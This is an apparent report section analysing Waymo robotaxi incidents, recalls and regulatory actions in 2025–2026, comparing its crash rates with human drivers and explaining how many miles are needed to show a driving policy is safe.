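In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the young pedestrians. It is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to the speed limit. This is close to asking whether the car's caution was calibrated, since a speed that suits an ordinary street may be too high outside a school. NHTSA has not published an answer, so the crash can't yet count as evidence for either cause.

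### A power outage and a flood

Waymo cars stopped during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the episode among the company's software problems, along with traffic disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks, but gives no cause for either. A car might stop at an unlit traffic signal because it can't interpret the signal, overestimates the danger of crossing, or is waiting for advice from a remote assistant. The evidence doesn't favor any of these explanations.

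A power outage that turns off traffic lights is especially difficult for a fleet of self-driving cars. Human drivers hesitate for different lengths of time at the affected junctions, and the bolder ones get traffic moving. Cars that run the same software may all hesitate in the same way at the same time, so a pause that would be harmless from one car can block many junctions.

Four months later, on 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo made the opposite mistake when it met floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May.

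The car detected the danger, but its software either underestimated the probability that the water was too deep or gave too little weight to what would happen if it was. The cause field in the filing is blank. The filing limits the defect to faster roads, where a stopped car is more exposed to the traffic behind it, so the software's calculation may have included the danger of stopping.

Slowing down when in doubt is often sensible, because a slower car can stop sooner if the danger is real. It is much less useful in front of a flood, because deep water is dangerous even to a car that enters it slowly. The simulated policies that Jaeger and colleagues studied showed a similar weakness when they averaged the speeds for stopping and continuing. The filing does not indicate whether Waymo's software works this way.

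On the day of the incident, Waymo began keeping its cars away from places and weather where faster roads had an elevated risk of flooding, as a first remedy while it worked on a permanent one. Such a restriction makes the service more cautious but does not improve the policy's ability to tell a puddle from a flood.

### Freeway construction zones

The recall that Waymo decided on in June 2026 covers 13 incursions into closed freeway lanes, which the company separates into two groups in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs that closed a ramp and drove past them into construction zones.

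On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", did not recognise the construction zone, or both. The filing does not specify how many of the seven cases each cause explains.

If the first half of that explanation is right, the cars accepted one danger to avoid another, so the error is hard to describe as simply too timid or too bold. The filing doesn't name the other hazards, but one may be a crash from behind, which a car on a freeway risks if it brakes hard or stops. Making such a car more cautious in general, for instance by lowering the α of a CVaR policy, could then make the error worse by adding weight to the hazard that the software already overrated. The developer would have to correct the weights of the two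 dangers relative to each other.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one car, told CBS News that he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Slade could not know what the software had recognised, so his account cannot explain why the car behaved this way.

Waymo addressed both possibilities with new software, which was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably and give them higher priority than other freeway hazards. The software also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in such a zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and returned to the freeways from 25 June.

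There is slight evidence against greater assertiveness having caused these incidents, because the flood and construction filings both cover software going back to March 2022, long before reporters noticed a bolder style. But Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in November 2025, so the older software had few chances to make this mistake, and its record on freeways can't rule out assertiveness as a cause.

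### California's freeway ban and the November recalls

The incursions started again in the autumn. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on a San Francisco freeway the next day. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets.

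The patrol vehicles were carrying out a traffic break. The motoring journalist Mack Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that an officer drives slowly from side to side across all the lanes with lights flashing, to slow the traffic behind and clear the road ahead. Drivers work out that they should stay back without a sign or signal instructing them to. Hogan thinks the software couldn't interpret the manoeuvre, which would make this a recognition failure. That is plausible, but the DMV's statement describes only what the car did.

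On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, the first of which concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. All eleven came after the June remedy, so either it had not fixed the original faults or the cars had met kinds of closures it didn't cover. Waymo has no new software for the problem yet and is keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

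That restriction creates another problem. Hogan asks what a robotaxi will do if police divert it towards a freeway it isn't allowed to use. The six cars on the closed ramp in 2024 were in much the same position.

The second recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It follows a crash in which a Waymo obeyed an officer and then lost sight of them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, reports that the car stopped when an officer signalled on 8 May 2026. Crossing traffic then reportedly hid the officer, and the car moved into a junction that looked clear and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

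If that account is right, the car weighted the officer's order correctly while the officer was in view, and the failure was in the software's record of a fact it had already recognised. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

These recalls and investigations involve seven different vehicle counts, and the differences say little about how serious each problem was.

| Date | Subject | Vehicles | Which vehicles |
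|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recall: chains and gates | 1,212 | Fifth-generation system |
| October 2025 | Investigation: school buses | 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate for the fifth generation |
| December 2025 | Recall: school buses | 3,067 | Fifth generation, with software from 20 August to 5 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Recall: floods | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations |
| June 2026 | Recall: construction zones | 3,871 | Fifth generation, capable of driverless freeway travel |
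| November 2026 | Query: school-bus repair | 2,895 | Vehicles under NHTSA's review |
| November 2026 | Recalls: closed lanes, hand signals | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations |

Waymo's own figure is a better guide than NHTSA's estimate where the two differ, because Waymo owns the cars and has records of their software. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) labels its figure of 2,000 as an estimate. Most of the later increase probably comes from fleet growth. Reuters doesn't explain why the query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall it examines. Waymo may have retired some of the recalled cars before the query.

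### Selectable driving profiles

Tesla lets the person in the car decide part of how cautiously the car drives. Its driver-assistance software offers several driving profiles, some gentler and others faster and readier to change lanes. Like the adjustable α of a CVaR policy, these profiles let one system drive in several styles. But the person choosing can't tell from a profile's name how much a faster style raises the risk of a crash. Nearby cyclists and drivers share that risk but have no say in the choice.

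A gentle profile, like a low α, can't correct recognition failures. Profiles also make crash statistics harder to interpret. If people choose the fast profile mostly on easy roads, its crash rate could look low even though it would raise the risk on any given road.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi one day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The article doesn't link the investigation to driving profiles.

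### Crash rates compared with human drivers

While the recalls accumulated, Waymo continued to report far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. A comparison covering nearly 100 million driverless miles, up to mid-2025, found 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, 80% fewer with any injury, and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. By June 2026 Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 92%, according to Engadget, and Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95%. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports 13 times fewer crashes with pedestrians over 170 million miles, a reduction of about 92%.

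Waymo collects crash data and publishes a comparison of its crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers on the same roads. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon whose analysis eWeek describes, likened the result to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment plainly works. However, he relied on Waymo's data, and he also called for independent verification and fuller reporting of crashes and miles.

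NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions outside analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that also supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times examined federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars.

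The gap is large enough that modest errors in the human benchmark would not close it. If the true human rate of serious crashes were only half of Waymo's estimate, a reported reduction of 92% would still be 84%. It is harder to tell whether Waymo's cars and human drivers face the same conditions. Waymo can withdraw its cars from flooded roads and from freeways, while many people have to drive there anyway. Avoiding dangerous conditions makes passengers safer, but it doesn't show that the policy drives well in them.

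The comparison also can't show whether caution is calibrated in rare situations. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus violations covered by its recall or from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so these incidents don't count toward its crash rate.

#### Crashes from behind

Crash counts miss most hesitation, even when it may do serious harm, as when a car blocks an ambulance. The crashes that reveal most about hesitation are those in which another driver runs into the back of the car. They were common in the 322 Californian reports discussed earlier, but their share of all crashes is hard to interpret. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes per million miles and are hit from behind in three of them. If an automated car has four crashes over the same distance and is hit from behind in three, the share rises from 30% to 75% because the car has fewer crashes of other kinds,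 although it is hit from behind just as often.

A developer would therefore need the crash rate per mile, compared with that of human drivers on the same streets. The count should also separate crashes after stops that any driver would make, such as at a red light, from crashes after stops with no apparent reason. A high rate of the second kind would be good evidence of excess caution, or at least of braking that other drivers can't anticipate. A low rate would not rule out excess caution, because people may learn to leave more room behind a car they recognise as a robotaxi.

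### How many miles it takes to show that a policy is safe

Even a perfect record gives only an upper limit on the risk. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in N miles is e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when rN is about 3. After N miles without a death, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below

3/N.

It takes about 300 million miles without a death to show that a policy causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles. In late 2025 NHTSA said Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NPR. At that pace, 300 million miles would take almost three years. A single death in that time would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles.

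By the same reasoning, a short run without collisions proves little. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026 ended in a collision, but that is consistent with a collision chance of up to 24% each time a car enters a closed lane. (This figure comes from the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/11), which is better than 3/N for so few events.) The DMV's concern about construction workers is therefore compatible with Waymo's statement that nobody was hurt.

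All this assumes a constant death rate, but a software update can change it. The release behind the school-bus recall reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and Waymo had replaced it by 17 November. The fleet drives about 18 million miles in nine weeks. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo could have concluded only that the release's death rate was below one per 6 million miles, about 17 times the level the developer wanted to rule out.

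An update could also make the cars markedly more dangerous without anyone noticing from the crash count. Suppose the old software had one serious crash per 50 million miles and an update doubled that rate. The chance of seeing no serious crash in the next 18 million miles, or nine weeks of driving, would be 49%, compared with 70% if the update had not changed the rate.

Changes in the rate of more frequent events can be detected sooner. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 school-bus violations a week, two weeks without a violation would have shown, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. Showing a tenfold improvement would have taken 20 school weeks without one. Waymo installs new software in stages, so it can compare cars running the new and old versions on the same streets. Simulation can add many miles, as long as the simulated road users react as real ones would.

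To apply the old software's safety record to an update, a developer has to argue that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. Waymo's August 2025 release shows how difficult this is. The release changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do, and in October the company's engineers traced a rise in illegal passes of stopped school buses to that change.
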